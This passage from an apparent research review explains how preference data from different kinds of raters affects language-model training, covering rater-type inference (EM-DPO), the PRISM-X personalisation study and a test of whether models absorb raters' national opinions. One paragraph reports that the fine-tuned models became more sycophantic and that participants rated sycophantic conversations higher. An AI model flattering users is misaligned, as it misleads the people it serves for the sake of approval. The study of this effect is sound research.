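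This works because independent raters' odds multiply, so their log-odds add. But it wastes data, because ten types who each find a pair evenly balanced would all agree only 0.2% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss of this kind that trains the language model directly and reaches the right answer must discard every disagreement. A developer who wants to keep those labels can train a separate reward model for each type and average the scores.

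They tested the agreement method on HH-RLHF's texts with three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The reward model ranked pairs in the same order as the average reward 93.9% of the time, up from 89.6% with ordinary training. For a language model trained directly on the labels, the figure rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, they drew new labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so the comparison doesn't account for what the method loses by discarding real disagreements.

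If only experts judged technical prompts, though, linking their labels reveals how much experts differ from one another, and nothing about lay raters.

### Inferring a rater's type

When nobody has recorded the types, an algorithm can try to infer them from each rater's choices. Chidambaram and colleagues do this with EM-DPO, which trains one language model for each of $K$ hidden types. It alternates between two steps. The first step estimates the probability that rater $i$ belongs to type $k$:

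$$\gamma_{ik} \propto \eta_k \prod_j P_k(\text{rater } i\text{'s choice } j),$$

where $\eta_k$ is the current estimate of the type's share of all raters, and $P_k$ is the probability that type $k$'s model gives to the choice. The second step retrains each model, counting every rater's labels in proportion to $\gamma_{ik}$, and updates the shares.

Suppose raters come in two equally common types, one that chooses the detailed answer 80% of the time and one that chooses it 40% of the time. A rater who chose it in seven of ten comparisons has an 83% probability of being the first type. That rater's labels then count 83% towards the first type's reward model and 17% towards the second's.

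Chidambaram and colleagues assume that prompts are unrelated to the rater's type on the grounds that developers assign prompts at random, but HH-RLHF, PRISM and Arena did not assign them that way. If the assumption fails, the inferred types can reintroduce confounding. In the example of experts and lay raters, suppose each rater gave one label and the algorithm starts with correct models. After a single update, the lay raters' model would estimate that they choose the detailed answer 58% of the time on technical prompts and 26% on everyday ones, when the true figure is 40% on both. The error arises because the algorithm does not account for how much a prompt reveals about the rater who wrote it, and so attributes many experts' labels on technical prompts to lay raters. With many labels per rater, the types become clearer and this error shrinks.

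The published tests used simulated raters. In one, 1,500 simulated people from four countries each answered 32 survey questions. EM-DPO's best model for each country predicted choices more accurately than a single DPO model for Britain (71.0% against 68.1%) and Pakistan (76.7% against 75.4%), but slightly less accurately for Indonesia and Mexico.

A harder test used three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and only one choice per person. With two options per choice, EM-DPO was right 51.5% and 55.0% of the time for the opposite personalities. With three options it reached 58.4% for both, while models trained on the true types reached 76.0% and 77.3%. The third option helped, as the theory predicts, but it didn't make up for having so little information about each person.

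A difference in attention can also look like a difference in taste. Cai and Li use a similar algorithm to infer how attentive users are. They point out that a fully attentive user whose true preference rate is 60% gives the same data as a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 whose true rate is 100%. They add a penalty that favours some explanations over others, but the choice then depends partly on the penalty rather than the data.

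A developer who knows every type still has to decide how to serve them all with one model. Shirali and colleagues favour the average reward. Chidambaram and colleagues minimise the largest regret, which is the most that any type loses compared with a model tuned just for that type. In the survey test, their method had a largest regret of 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO.

### Personalised models and real users

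A developer can also give each rater their own parameters instead of grouping raters into types. *PRISM-X* tested this with 530 of PRISM's original participants, about two years after they had rated AI responses. The researchers had used PRISM's ratings to fine-tune two versions of the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1.

One version of the model was trained on all participants' pooled preferences. The personalised version also learned ten "soft tokens" for each participant, which are lists of numbers placed before the prompt and processed like extra words. Each participant's tokens are a weighted mix of components shared by all participants, so the model can learn one person's preferences partly from other people's data. Training also fits a generic set of tokens for people who aren't in the training data.

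Participants wrote their own prompts and compared these two models with an unmodified Llama and with a Llama that was given a written description of the participant. They didn't know which model was which.

| Model | Chosen as best opening answer | Rating after the conversation, relative to unmodified Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | 0 |
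| With a written description | 17.7% | –3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on pooled preferences. Personalisation added a statistically significant 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, but participants' final rankings did not clearly separate the two fine-tuned models. Answer length explains part of the fine-tuned models' lead over the unmodified model, whose answers were shorter, but not the small difference between the two, since their answers averaged about the same length. The written descriptions did badly largely because they led to even shorter answers, and larger models may use such descriptions better.

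The researchers suggest that the pooled model may already have been personalising its answers, because a prompt reveals something about the person who wrote it. The false rule about detail and technical questions arises in the same way. That rule is useful if the same people return and ask about similar subjects, as PRISM's participants may have done. *PRISM-X* therefore measures how well the models serve their usual users, and can't show how well they would serve someone whose question is unusual for their group. Having participants also judge answers to one another's prompts would help to test this.

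Taking the rater into account also doesn't stop a model from learning preferences that a developer may not want to reinforce. The fine-tuned models scored 0.5 points higher for sycophancy on a 10-point scale, and participants gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations even after allowing for length.

*PRISM-X* also gives reason to doubt the simulated raters in the other experiments. The researchers had GPT-4o play each participant, using their demographics and self-descriptions. When GPT-4o ranked responses from the participant's own conversations, it picked the same favourite as the participant 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. When GPT-4o also wrote the prompts, it left out subjects that real participants raised, such as abortion and immigration. A simulation like this can't reproduce the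 link between what people ask and what they like that causes the confounding.

On a 100-point acceptability scale, participants gave an average of 74 to methods that use people's explicit input and 53 to methods that infer preferences from chat history, demographics or psychological traits.

### Whether models absorb the traits of a group of raters

If preference labels reflect who the raters are, a model trained on them might learn more than which responses the raters prefer. For example, a model trained on British raters' choices about recipes could, in principle, come to express British opinions about politics. One small experiment looked for this kind of transfer and found no reliable evidence of it.

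The researchers trained a separate small language model on PRISM's unguided conversations from each of four countries (the US, the UK, Chile and Mexico), using about 600 preference pairs per country. They then compared how the models and people in each country answered international opinion surveys. The US and UK models were slightly closer to their own country's opinions than to other countries' opinions, while the Chilean and Mexican models were closer to other countries' opinions. The confidence intervals for all four differences included zero.

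Differences in style were also slight. Of 22 features in answers to neutral prompts, three differed reliably between the US and UK models, and about one would be expected to by chance. A classifier that used all 22 features identified which model wrote an answer 52.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for always guessing "US", because there were slightly more US answers.

This null result is weak evidence that transfer doesn't happen. The models had only half a billion parameters and little training data, so a commercial-scale model could show a larger effect. With only one model per country, it is also hard to separate the raters' influence from the randomness of training. Even a clear difference between the models would have been hard to interpret, because participants wrote their own prompts. For instance, the US model used slightly more colons, which could reflect American taste or just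 more requests for lists.
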